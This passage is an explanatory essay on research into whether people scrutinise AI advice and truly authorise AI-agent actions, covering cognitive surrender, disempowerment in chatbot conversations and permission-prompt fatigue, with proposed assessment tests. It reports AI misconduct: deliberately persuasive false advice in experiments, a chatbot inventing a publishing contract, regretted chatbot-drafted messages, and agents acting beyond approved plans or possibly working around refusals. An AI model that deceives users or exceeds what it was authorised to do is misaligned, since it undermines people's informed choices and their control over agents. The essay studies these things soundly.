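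A single score can hide whether a person weighs the advice. One measure that Sabouri and colleagues use gives a person +1 for changing to the right answer, −1 for changing to the wrong one, and 0 for not changing. Someone who rightly ignores bad advice and someone who wrongly ignores good advice both score 0. It is safer to report separately how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice.

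An even mix of right and wrong advice is convenient for a test, but real chatbots may be right much more often. Suppose the chatbot is right in 95 of every 100 disagreements, and the three users switch at the same rates as before. Nadia would now end up right about 91 times and Tom about 89, so she would do slightly better even though she hardly weighs the advice.

Weighing still matters when an AI is very good, but a person may weigh its record rather than each answer. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, accept that deferring to a statistically superior system can be the best choice. Nadia may have looked at the chatbot's record and decided to follow it from then on, as people do with a good accountant. That seems reasonable as long as she has evidence of its record on similar questions and would notice if it got worse.

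But she would catch only about one in ten of the chatbot's mistakes, while Tom would catch three quarters. The difference hardly matters for mistakes about film trivia, but if one of them concerns heart failure, Tom's habits are worth the two extra errors.

### Do people notice planted errors?

Shaw and Nave planted errors in puzzles that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but most people first think it costs 10.

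In the first experiment, 359 people at a university laboratory solved seven such puzzles. About a third worked alone, and the rest could consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) inside the survey whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation.

Participants who had the chatbot used it on just over half of the puzzles. When they used it, they followed its answer 92.7 percent of the time if it was right and 79.8 percent of the time if it was wrong. This 13-point difference is much closer to Nadia's than to Tom's.

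The 79.8 percent figure probably overstates the chatbot's influence, though. Shaw and Nave didn't collect a first answer before the advice, and the planted answer was the one people tend to give anyway. Some participants counted as following the advice would have given the same answer without it.

The accuracy figures don't have this problem. People working alone got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right. With the chatbot available, participants got 71.0 percent right when it was set to give correct advice and 31.5 percent when it was set to give wrong advice. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 points, even though this average includes the many puzzles on which participants never opened the chat. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65 to 77 percent, and participants who happened to get more wrong advice were not significantly less confident.

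Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In their three experiments combined, when participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they gave its wrong answer 73.2 percent of the time, which Shaw and Nave counted as surrender. Participants rejected the chatbot's answer and found the right one in 19.7 percent of these cases, and rejected it but were still wrong in the remaining 7.1 percent.

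This evidence doesn't fully support the term "surrender". A participant who worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing counts as having surrendered, just like one who copied the answer without reading. The experiments show that people often failed to reject wrong advice, but can't show how hard each person thought about it.

The second experiment, with 485 people, gave half of them only 30 seconds per puzzle. One might expect people in a hurry to follow more bad advice, but they followed wrong answers 72.3 percent of the time, compared with 74.6 percent for people without a limit. The time limit mainly hurt their ability to do better than the chatbot. In the pooled analysis, people under time pressure who rejected a wrong answer usually failed to give the right one. (Running out of time counted as a wrong answer.)

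### What happens to "I don't know"

A person who weighs advice will sometimes conclude that neither she nor the adviser knows the answer. Marta, for instance, could then leave the dose alone and ring her surgery. Most experiments on advice make participants pick an answer, so researchers can't detect when someone reaches this conclusion.

Marcoccia and colleagues let people decline to answer. Their five experiments, with 3,132 participants in total, used six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about online because language models tend to make up answers to such questions. Their model, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong.

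In each experiment, some participants could get the AI's answer and others had no AI. In the last three experiments, some participants also earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for saying "I don't know". The table shows how often people declined to answer:

| Experiment | No AI, unpaid | AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
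| 1a: live AI on request | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b: recorded AI answers on request | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2: as 1b, with confidence ratings | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3: as 1b, with payment reminders | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4: as 3, but the AI's answer appeared automatically | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

People who saw the AI's answer almost never said "I don't know", whether or not they had asked for it. Without payment, people with AI got 9.2 percent of the questions right on average, and people without it got 27.5 percent. The AI group attempted more questions but gave fewer right answers, so the bad advice must have replaced some answers they would otherwise have got right. In the one experiment that measured confidence, the average rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale.

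This may have been sensible delegation, although Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't have been, because the advice was usually wrong. Whether it is sensible to delegate depends on what a person has reason to expect, and the participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Some of the stronger models the researchers checked, such as GPT-5.5, often answered all but the hardest question correctly, so someone used to a good chatbot might reasonably have expected the AI to know about films.

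Still, the participants' confidence is hard to defend on the same grounds. They had an answer from an unnamed AI about something like the colour of a cartoon turtle, and nothing to check it against. A person could sensibly give that answer as her best guess and still rate her confidence at 40.

### Do money and feedback help?

Paying people for accuracy made them more careful. In the second experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues, payment reduced how often participants asked for the AI's answer from an average of 5.44 times out of six to 4.93. In the third, which reminded participants of the payment on every question, the average fell from 5.27 to 4.53. Payment also raised accuracy with AI from 10 to 17 percent in the second experiment, from 11 to 16 percent in the third and from 7 to 14 percent in the fourth.

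Payment had less effect on how often people said "I don't know". It made no significant difference in the second experiment, and in the later two it raised the rate among people with AI to only 7 or 8 percent. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken this effect, but they didn't find this in any of the three experiments.

They conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their capacity to do so. The improvement with payment partly supports this. A ten-cent payment gives people no new knowledge about films, so some of the paid participants must have used knowledge or doubts that unpaid participants had and ignored. But payment closed only about a third of the accuracy gap between people with and without AI. The rest might reflect unwillingness that a few cents couldn't overcome, or an inability to tell that the answers were wrong.

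In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3 percent of the time, compared with 20.0 percent for the other half. They also followed right advice slightly more often, 92.2 percent of the time compared with 87.6 percent.

The participants rejected more of the chatbot's wrong answers but not more of its right ones, which is better evidence that they weighed the advice than a rise in rejections alone. If they had only become more suspicious of the chatbot, they would have rejected more right answers too. They still followed most of the wrong answers, however, and because the same people got both the money and the feedback, this experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

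### Learning how far to trust an adviser

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, used four experiments to isolate the effect of feedback. They also tested judging the adviser by its record instead of examining every answer, an approach that might excuse Nadia.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics, probability and logic, and got about half right. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again. The adviser was a language model (GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments) instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as possible, using false information if necessary. In the first four conversations, a "helpful" adviser always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. In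 the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

The third experiment, with 420 psychology undergraduates, is the most useful one here. Its last question was the one that each student had answered correctly with the greatest confidence, 95 percent on average. The adviser then argued for the wrong answer. These are the percentages of students whom it talked out of the right one:

| | Adviser right four times before | Adviser wrong four times before |
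|---|---|---|
| Students learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| Students got no feedback | 38% | 48% |

The students learned to distrust the bad adviser only when they got feedback. Without feedback, the difference between 38 and 48 percent is small enough to be chance. The second experiment gave no feedback and used the questions that students were least sure about. In that experiment, the adviser persuaded them about 90 percent of the time, regardless of its record.

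The 67 percent is worrying for a different reason. These students used feedback properly, learning from four good answers that the adviser was reliable, but two thirds of them then gave up a right answer they had been almost certain of. The feedback didn't help them judge the particular answer they were given. Trusting a source on its record may be quite reasonable, but it gives little protection against the source's first serious mistake.

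The students could judge individual answers to some extent. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, where students got no feedback, an adviser that disagreed with them persuaded them 81 percent of the time when it was right and 48 percent when it was wrong. This gap was much larger than Nadia's, but it disappeared for students who saw only a one-line hint with no reasons, which suggests that the other students were responding to the arguments.

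However, this ability depended heavily on confidence. Pooling all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 90 percent sure of their own answer were about 17 percentage points more likely to accept a true argument than a false one. For people who were 50 percent sure, the difference was about 1 point. People mostly consult chatbots about things they are unsure of, and Marta had no firm view about her ankles before she asked.

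People's stated opinions of an adviser are also a poor guide to whether they will follow its advice. In the first experiment, students who received feedback rated the unhelpful adviser's reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, but it still persuaded 61 percent of them on the last question. An assessor therefore learns little from hearing that Marta "takes these things with a pinch of salt".

Expertise by itself is also not a good sign. Students who said they knew more physics, logic or probability got more of the initial questions right but were no better at resisting the adviser. Students who enjoyed effortful thinking resisted somewhat better. Shaw and Nave found a similar advantage for such people when the chatbot in their study was wrong, and found that people who trusted AI more followed more of its wrong answers.

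The fourth experiment compared human advisers with AI ones, now running on GPT-5. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online and gave all the decision-makers feedback. Across all conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83 percent of the time and with human advisers 65 percent of the time. On the first question where adviser and participant disagreed, before either kind of adviser had a track record, the figures were 83 percent for the AI and 50 percent for humans.

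The human advisers were other participants with no special knowledge of the questions, and they sometimes had to argue for an answer they thought was wrong. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as theirs. This result therefore doesn't show that people trust chatbots more than doctors. The more useful finding is that people mostly trusted the AI from the beginning and stopped only when feedback showed that it was wrong. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and come to trust a helpful adviser, but they found only weak signs of growing trust.

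### From quiz questions to real decisions

Marta's decision differs from these experiments in several ways, some of which make the results look too pessimistic.

The stakes in the experiments were tiny. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for right answers, and the largest possible bonus in Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments was 60 cents. Since even small payments made people more careful, larger stakes may well make them more careful still. But nobody in these experiments was frightened or in pain, and it isn't clear that people weigh advice better when they're worried than when they're bored.

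Outside sources matter more. Jones and colleagues excluded participants who admitted looking things up, and Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use other aids. Marcoccia and colleagues didn't record whether people checked the AI's answers elsewhere. These experiments therefore mostly measure how well people can weigh advice using only their own knowledge and reasoning. If Marta reliably reads the leaflet in the box or rings a pharmacist before changing a dose, she may weigh advice well in practice even though she would fail in the laboratory.

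Marta also has until the evening to think about her tablet, while the conversations in Jones and colleagues' first experiment lasted 1.2 minutes on average. All of the experiments recorded people's answers almost immediately, so they can't show how many participants would have changed their minds by the next morning.

Another objection is that Jones and colleagues' adviser was trying to mislead people, which may make it more convincing than a chatbot that makes an unintentional mistake. But in Marcoccia and colleagues' study, a model's ordinary mistakes, given in brief answers with no instruction to persuade, were enough to nearly eliminate "I don't know" responses. Nobody planted the errors in the British medical trial either, and its participants chose among the models' suggestions barely better than chance.

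The effect of error frequency on the results is less clear. Marcoccia and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. They might, because good advice gives them even less reason to hold back. With an AI that is usually right, people who declined to answer would miss right answers, so the loss of "I don't know" would be much less of a problem.

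Real life could be worse, mainly because feedback may come late or never. A participant who learns the right answer within seconds can connect it to the advice. Marta may never find out whether the smaller dose brought the swelling down, and she won't feel it if her blood pressure rises. Her situation is like that of the students who got no feedback, who relied as much on an adviser that had been wrong four times as on one that had been right.

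Finally, these experiments used questions with one correct answer. If someone asks a chatbot whether to leave her job, a researcher can't plant a wrong answer, because the right one depends on what she cares about. The researcher can instead vary the quality of the reasons. *Tailored to you* describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people were much less likely to adopt moral advice that came with bad justifications. The researcher can also plant a factual error in the advice, such as a wrong notice period, and see whether she checks it.

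There is little evidence about advice that people acted on outside the laboratory. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. This is some evidence that the laboratory results apply to more than trivia. But the study relies on people's own reports, and a report of following advice, like Marta's halved tablet, doesn't show whether the person would have rejected worse advice.

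### Ability and habit

A person may be able to weigh advice but not be in the habit of doing so, and the experiments are mainly evidence about habit. Unpaid participants who follow a wrong answer about a film show what people do when little depends on the answer. Paid participants give a better idea of ability, because some of them rejected wrong advice that they would otherwise have followed. Even their results set only a lower limit on ability, since people might do better with larger stakes, more time or a warning.

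Group averages also reveal little about any one person, so an assessor can't infer that Marta surrendered to a chatbot because most participants in a study followed wrong answers. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, for example, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or never.

But the assessor can use the same method with Marta herself. He would choose practice questions about everyday health, write down her answer to each, show her a chatbot's advice, some of it wrong, and ask again. He would count how often she switched to right advice and how often to wrong advice, as in the table of invented users. The questions should not be about her own treatment, and he should correct every planted error before she leaves, in case she remembers it as fact.

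A tester would need to plant more than two or three errors in the advice. Someone who rejects bad advice only half the time has a one in eight chance of rejecting three errors in a row and looking like a careful user. With six errors, the chance falls to one in 64.

What the tester tells the user beforehand also affects what the test measures. If the tester says that some of the advice is wrong and asks the user to find it, the test measures ability. If the tester says only that the user may use the chatbot as usual, the test gets closer to measuring habits, although people are usually more careful when someone is watching.

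It is worth testing Marta twice, first without the warning and then with it. If she catches the errors only after the warning, she can weigh advice but needs a reason to do so, and a product that makes her stop and think before accepting might be enough. If she misses them even with the warning, putting one under every answer won't help her much, and she needs someone to check the advice with her before she changes a dose.

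## How to test whether a person has authorised what they accepted

Suppose Marta catches every planted error in the practice questions. She has shown that she can weigh advice, but the assessor still doesn't know whether she authorised halving the tablet by making her own free and informed decision, or just went along with it.

Someone who adopts an AI's advice on a personal matter acts for herself, so the question is whether her decision reflects what she cares about. Approving an AI agent's action raises a different question, because the agent then acts in her name and may do something her approval didn't cover.

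Rosa, another invented user, doesn't know how to answer her sister, who has asked to borrow £2,000. She describes some family history to a chatbot, which tells her that her sister is taking advantage of her and writes a message refusing the loan. Rosa sends the message unchanged.

### Messages that people sent and regretted

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns like this in 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't really her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

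A person can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. In one of their examples, someone wants to protect a forest but is short of time, so he has an AI draft his public comment on a plan to clear it. If the draft misstates his position, he still sees the facts correctly and knows what he values, but his comment doesn't express those values.

Anthropic used its own models to rate the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of disempowerment, and looked for signs that moderate or severe cases had led to actual harm.

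| Kind | What counts as severe | Conversations with severe potential | Conversations with signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI confirms a delusion or makes up information | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgement distortion | The user systematically leaves moral judgement to the AI | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None found |
| Action distortion | The user hands over many decisions and actions in different areas of life | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | 0.018% |

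Severe cases were rare overall, but milder ones were common in some areas. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 percent of those about health and wellness, and under 1 percent of those about software development. For assessing a product that gives relationship advice, the 8 percent figure matters more than the overall rates.

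The study mostly measures the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values or what she does after closing the chat. Sharma and colleagues compare this to seeing a doctor, who controls both the prescription and much of what the patient knows about her illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment, but whether the patient is disempowered depends on whether the doctor does what she considers best for herself. Rosa's conversation might count towards action distortion even if she had always wanted to refuse the loan.

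Sharma and colleagues think the figures for actual harm, by contrast, are probably too low, because they include a regretted message only if the user came back and mentioned the regret in the same conversation.

The study's best evidence about authorisation comes from messages that users regretted sending. In one group of about 50 cases, users had sent partners, former partners and relatives messages that the chatbot drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it at once, often after a rejection or a worse quarrel. To protect privacy, the paper gives typical phrases instead of exact quotations, and one of them is "it wasn't me". People who regret a decision that was fully their own don't usually disown it in this way.

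Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their values. But it was above average when users had apparently adopted false beliefs, presumably because they didn't know they were false.

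A good rating straight after the conversation is therefore poor evidence that a person authorised the advice. The ratings are also limited because only some users leave them, each covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

Two of the four authors, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic, so the company was partly studying its own product with its own models. The findings are unflattering, so the authors are less likely to have softened them, and they published their rating instructions so others can try them on other chatbots. But outsiders can't check the ratings against the transcripts, which are private. In a validation test, more than 95 percent of Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the broad pattern,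 and they may not hold for other companies' chatbots.

### Can a person have options but no real choice?

Rosa at least knew that she could lend the money or refuse. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that an AI can leave a person with plenty of options but weaken her ability to form the goals she is choosing between.

The argument starts from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's account of big decisions, such as choosing a career. These change the person who makes them, are hard to reverse, and leave her aware of the life she didn't choose. She *opts* if she faces the decision as her own. She *converts* if someone pushes her into new values in a way that overrides her agency, and she *drifts* if she ends up in a new life through inertia and small steps. The three differ in how she came to her new life, and any of them may leave her happy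 or unhappy with it.

Big decisions are also hard because people often make them before they know what they want. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences change what people value, so they can't fully judge those experiences in advance. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes how people work towards something whose value they only partly grasp. According to Ji, this takes time, practice, disappointment and second thoughts.

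Ji claims that current AI systems tend to cut this process short. They turn a half-formed wish into a confident plan, often while encouraging the person, and one future starts to look settled before she has tested whether she wants it. She still compares options and selects one, so from the outside she seems to have opted, which Ji calls the illusion of opting.

Ji's examples only partly support the claim. A security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry spent months talking to a chatbot that praised his poems, promised him a 100,000-yuan publishing contract and sent him to meet an agent who never came. The chatbot had made up the offer and the meeting, so ordinary deception explains most of the harm. Ji also describes what is mainly a labour-market problem, in which a student chooses computer science because AI makes it look valuable, while AI is also changing the junior jobs she hopes to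 get.

A clearer case would be a school leaver who likes plants and being outdoors. She asks a chatbot what to study, and it lists five careers, ranked by how well they suit her, with salaries and application dates. She applies for the top one that week. Nothing in the answer was false and nobody pressured her, but she never found out whether she wanted to work with plants or only to garden in her spare time.

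Ji accepts that parents, teachers, employers and whole cultures also shape what people want, and that nobody forms their goals alone. But Ji argues that AI compresses many loose, revisable influences into one fast, closed path. A school leaver normally hears from several people over several years, and their disagreements give her room to change her mind.

The answer is plausible, but it describes a difference of degree, and human influence isn't always better. A family that has always expected its eldest son to take over the farm may leave him less freedom to decide what he wants than a chatbot would, and the chatbot will argue the other side within seconds if he asks. Ji also gives no data on whether people who use AI form their ends faster or consider fewer alternatives. The argument is a good reason to ask how a person came to want something, but not to presume that an AI's influence makes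 her wishes less her own than her mother's would.

Ji is most persuasive about people for whom the AI is almost the only adviser. An AI's career recommendation may decide the matter for someone who has no well-informed parents or friends to consult, and that person would also find it harder to recover from a mistake. Sharma and colleagues estimate that in about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance on the chatbot, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. An assessor should therefore ask who else influenced the decision.

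### Deferring on purpose

Rosa might say that she meant to do what the chatbot told her. She always gives in to her sister when she's tired, so last year she decided to let something calmer handle requests for money. If that's true, she was following her own rule when she sent the message unchanged.

A person can autonomously choose to defer. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as disempowering in itself, and they mention adults who voluntarily enter relationships in which they give up authority. They do worry about such arrangements without informed consent or adequate safeguards.

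*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) explains why deferring can make sense. On the usual view, people are autonomous if they have the necessary mental abilities and their motives and values are their own. Someone can give up some autonomy in one task to pursue higher goals more effectively, like a programmer who loses some skill at coding alone but produces better code with an AI's help. Buijsman and colleagues are much more worried about people giving up control over their decisions and values.

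That worry seems right, partly because some advice is harder to check. Nadia followed a chatbot because of its record, and she could count its right and wrong answers. Rosa can't do that for questions like whether to lend her sister money, because the right answer depends on what she values. She could still have reasons to trust an adviser on such questions, as people trust an old friend who knows them well, but a good record on tax or medicine would not be one of them.

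A person who defers also needs to notice when to stop deferring. Buijsman and colleagues point out that many other technologies give warnings. For example, a radiologist can see when a patient doesn't hold their breath for the whole scan, and can pause it. Chatbots usually give no such sign, and bad advice about a sister reads as smoothly as good advice.

Rosa's deference is her own if she can explain why she chose it, which matters it covers and what would make her end it. The assessor could ask, "What would you never let it decide?" If she answers, "Anything about my children," she has probably thought about the arrangement. Someone who drifted into it one question at a time may have no answer. Some of the most dependent users in the Claude conversations asked the chatbot things like whether to shower or eat first, and probably few of them had ever decided to hand over such matters.

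### Three tests for personal advice

The simplest test is whether Rosa can give her own reason for refusing the loan. The assessor asks her why she refused when she doesn't have the chat in front of her. "It said she was taking advantage of me" only repeats the chatbot. "I lent her money before and we didn't speak for a year" is a reason of her own. The chatbot may have mentioned it first, just as friends and books often give people reasons, as long as Rosa can say why it matters to her.

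Since people can make up plausible reasons afterwards, a good answer is weak evidence that she authorised the message. Having no answer is stronger evidence that she didn't. The assessor should still give her time, because some people know what they think but have trouble explaining it.

A more revealing test is whether Rosa would have rejected the opposite advice. If she would have lent the money just as readily had the chatbot advised it, her decision depended on the chatbot and hardly at all on what she wanted. Unlike planting errors to test whether someone weighs advice, this test works even when lending and refusing are both reasonable, because the assessor is only checking whether Rosa's values made a difference.

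Asking the person directly won't work well, because most people will say they would have ignored advice they disagreed with. An experiment can answer the question for a group. Suppose 200 people read about the same family dilemma over whether to make a loan. A chatbot advises half of them, chosen at random, to refuse the loan and the other half to make it, with equally good reasons each way. Of those advised to refuse, 80 out of 100 refuse, compared with 20 out of 100 of those advised to make the loan.

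Those 20 people refused against the chatbot's advice, so about 20 in every hundred would refuse whatever it said. The other 60 refusals in the first half came from people who would have lent the money if the chatbot had advised it. The remaining 20 in every hundred would lend whatever it said. This assumes that nobody does the opposite of the advice just to be contrary. A product that moves 60 percent of its users in either direction on a personal matter is making many of their decisions for them.

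To test Rosa, the assessor can give her a series of invented dilemmas, have her write down what matters to her in each, and then show her advice that sometimes conflicts with what she wrote. The assessor shouldn't involve her real sister in the experiment. When little is at stake, such as in a choice between two films, people aren't at fault for following a chatbot's advice whether or not it fits what matters to them.

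The last test is whether Rosa still endorses the choice later. A few weeks is probably long enough for the chatbot's wording to fade and for her to see some consequences. But people judge decisions by how they turned out. If her sister stops speaking to her, Rosa may regret a message she fully authorised. She may also be pleased with a message she never thought about if her sister finds the money elsewhere.

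It helps to ask Rosa how she decided as well as what she thinks of the result, for example, "Would you want to decide something like this in the same way again?" A yes still isn't conclusive. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them went on believing them, so they would presumably have endorsed their choices. The assessor should therefore correct any factual mistakes before asking. If the chatbot had no basis for claiming that Rosa's sister was taking advantage of her, the assessor should tell Rosa that before asking whether she stands by the message.

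All three tests need slight changes for people who defer on purpose. These people would fail the test of the opposite answer because they intend to follow whichever answer they get, so the tests should be applied to their decision to defer. Rosa should have a reason for letting the chatbot decide, should be willing to stop if its advice began to go against things she cares about, and should still endorse deferring to it some weeks later. If she would have followed either answer but never chose to defer, she acquiesced, even if she is happy with the result.

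### How people answer permission prompts

A person using an AI agent approves actions that the agent then takes, such as deleting a file or sending a message. Many agents show a permission prompt first. Programmers who use AI agents see these prompts constantly. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 of these programmers and surveyed another 115 about how they respond to the prompts.

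Of the 107 people who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 percent said they skim them, and 20.6 percent said they approve by default. About a third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeats the point of being faster.

Most respondents did say they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges (76.6 percent) and at unexpected requests (63.6 percent). Many also said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data (61.7 percent) or full administrator rights (56.1 percent).

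These figures come from volunteers' descriptions of their own habits, and Salerno and colleagues did not watch them work. People tend to overestimate how carefully they read, so the real figures for skimming and default approval are probably higher.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Salerno and colleagues cite a figure of 93 percent from that post.

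Even a careful user might approve 97 percent of prompts, since Anthropic says that most are probably for safe, routine commands. The results of an Anthropic test, relayed by the blog Hyrax, are more worrying. Testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6 percent. They stopped about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used these figures to justify replacing most of the prompts with an automatic reviewer, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The company therefore had a reason to publish results that make human approval look bad. Testers may also be less careful than people whose own files are at risk. Still, the fall from 17 to 5 percent fits what the programmers told Salerno and colleagues about getting used to the prompts.

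Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent proposes before it starts work, and concludes that programmers read plans carefully but click through single prompts by reflex. That may be true, but people could also reject plans more often because plans more often need changing. A plan involves many choices the user may have a preference about, while a command to list the files in a folder involves almost none.

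Letting users set the rules in advance doesn't clearly solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Ting Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Some approved or rejected each action themselves, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote their own policies. The policies stopped fewer overreaching actions than either alternative. The people who wrote them had mostly set their rules to "ask me", and when the agent asked, they often said yes.

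### Why the approval rate reveals so little

Nobody can tell from the approval rate alone whether a user is authorising anything. In an invented example, Ingrid and Omar each have an agent update the prices on a shop's website. Each agent makes 200 requests, of which 190 belong to the task and 10 fall outside it, such as opening customers' emails or deleting old orders. Ingrid reads every request and rejects exactly those 10, while Omar reads nothing and approves 190 at random, so both have an approval rate of 95%.

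| | Ingrid | Omar (on average) |
|---|---|---|
| Approved requests that belonged to the task | 190 of 190 | 180.5 of 190 |
| Approved requests outside the task | 0 of 10 | 9.5 of 10 |
| Approval rate | 95% | 95% |

Omar rejects one request in 20, so he stops an average of 0.5 of the 10 requests outside the task. There is a 59 percent chance that he stops none of them. A manager who saw only Omar's and Ingrid's approval rates could not tell the two apart.

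An assessor cannot always tell from the log whether a request fell outside the task. That depends on what the user wanted, and Omar can always say that he was happy for the agent to delete the old orders. For a reliable test, the assessor has to plant requests that everyone agreed beforehand were outside the task.

The best source of requests to plant is the user's own limits. Before the session, the assessor asks the user, Omar, to describe the task and list what the agent must not do. If he says it must never open customers' emails, the assessor plants a request to open them. If Omar accepts it, he can't later claim that he meant to allow it, unless he changed his mind and can say why.

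The planted requests should look like the others and be rare enough that the person doesn't start expecting them. Some should come early and some after at least 50 prompts, when the testers in Anthropic's figures had almost stopped catching anything. The agent should work on a copy of the website so that an approval does no harm.

Someone who rejects one request in 20 at random would catch three or more of 10 planted requests only about once in 100 tests. If Omar catches three, that is good evidence that he is reading some of the requests, although he would still have missed seven. The assessor should also count how many proper requests he rejects, because someone who rejects everything would catch all 10.

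Some requests are within a user's limits but easy to misread, so the assessor should also occasionally ask after an approval, "What did you just let it do, and why does the task need it?" A user who can't answer has approved the request without authorising anything in particular.

### When the plan changes

Marta asks an AI agent to get her an appointment with her doctor this week. The agent asks to send her symptoms to the surgery, and she approves. The surgery has nothing until next month, so the agent enters the same symptoms and her phone number in a private clinic's booking form. Marta had agreed to tell her own doctor's surgery. She couldn't have intended to tell the clinic, because that step wasn't in the plan she approved. This would be true even if the prompt had said only "Share health information to book an appointment", although her approval might then technically cover the clinic.

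*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed this problem. Most consent systems treat consent as a single event that is over once the agreed action has happened. But an agent's task may involve many smaller actions, and when one fails, the agent tries another. In the paper's example, an agent gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to the next. The first restaurant keeps the address, although the user got nothing in return.

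An agent can also do more than the user asked while staying within its permissions. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that he had given an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project, but it changed others too. He had technically permitted the other changes but had not authorised them.

Asking for approval at every step would make things worse, because people would get used to the prompts and stop reading them. Jenkins and colleagues point to cookie banners as a warning. They suggest that an agent could ask only when it departs from what the user expects, and that the most sensitive decisions could require the user to prove her identity instead of clicking yes. They say it is still an open question where to set the threshold for asking.

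Broad permission can also count as authorisation, as when someone tells a builder to fix the roof for up to £500 and leaves the details to him. If Marta had told the agent to find any appointment this week for up to £80, the private clinic would have been within her instructions, with no need for a new prompt. But her permission would count as authorisation only if she understood how much she was leaving open.

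An assessor can test this by making the first plan fail. In a trial with made-up data, the surgery has no appointments, and the assessor watches whether the agent asks Marta for approval again before it contacts anyone new. If it does, Marta should be able to say what has changed since her first approval. If it doesn't, the product is at fault, and Marta could not have prevented the problem by being more careful.

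Refusing permission raises a similar problem. After another programmer rejected several of an agent's requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it was respecting his limits or getting around them. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users choose between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach. For example, an agent told not to open a password file could still find the passwords elsewhere, unless the user ruled out anything that needs them.

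### Taking permission back

People normally expect to be able to withdraw permission. In *Delegation Rights*, Zhang and Xu (2026) include this in their definition of a user's right to have an agent operate her online accounts. Under their definition, the user must be able to end the agent's access, and the agent may never do more than she could do herself.

Ending the agent's access may not end what it started. Jenkins and colleagues warn that if one agent has passed part of the task to another, the second may carry on as though the user still consented. Companies that have already received her data may have stored it. If Marta presses "stop" after the agent has sent the form to the clinic, the clinic still has her symptoms, and its own booking agent may text her about an appointment the next morning. (Who should answer for that is a separate question, because several companies are involved.)

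She may still have authorised the first step. Many valid permissions can't be withdrawn after a certain point, such as permission to post a letter once it is in the box. But she needs to know about that point before she passes it. The programmers in the October study cared a lot about whether they could undo an action, and Salerno and colleagues suggest that permission prompts should say whether they can. For Marta, the prompt could say that the clinic will keep her details even if she cancels.

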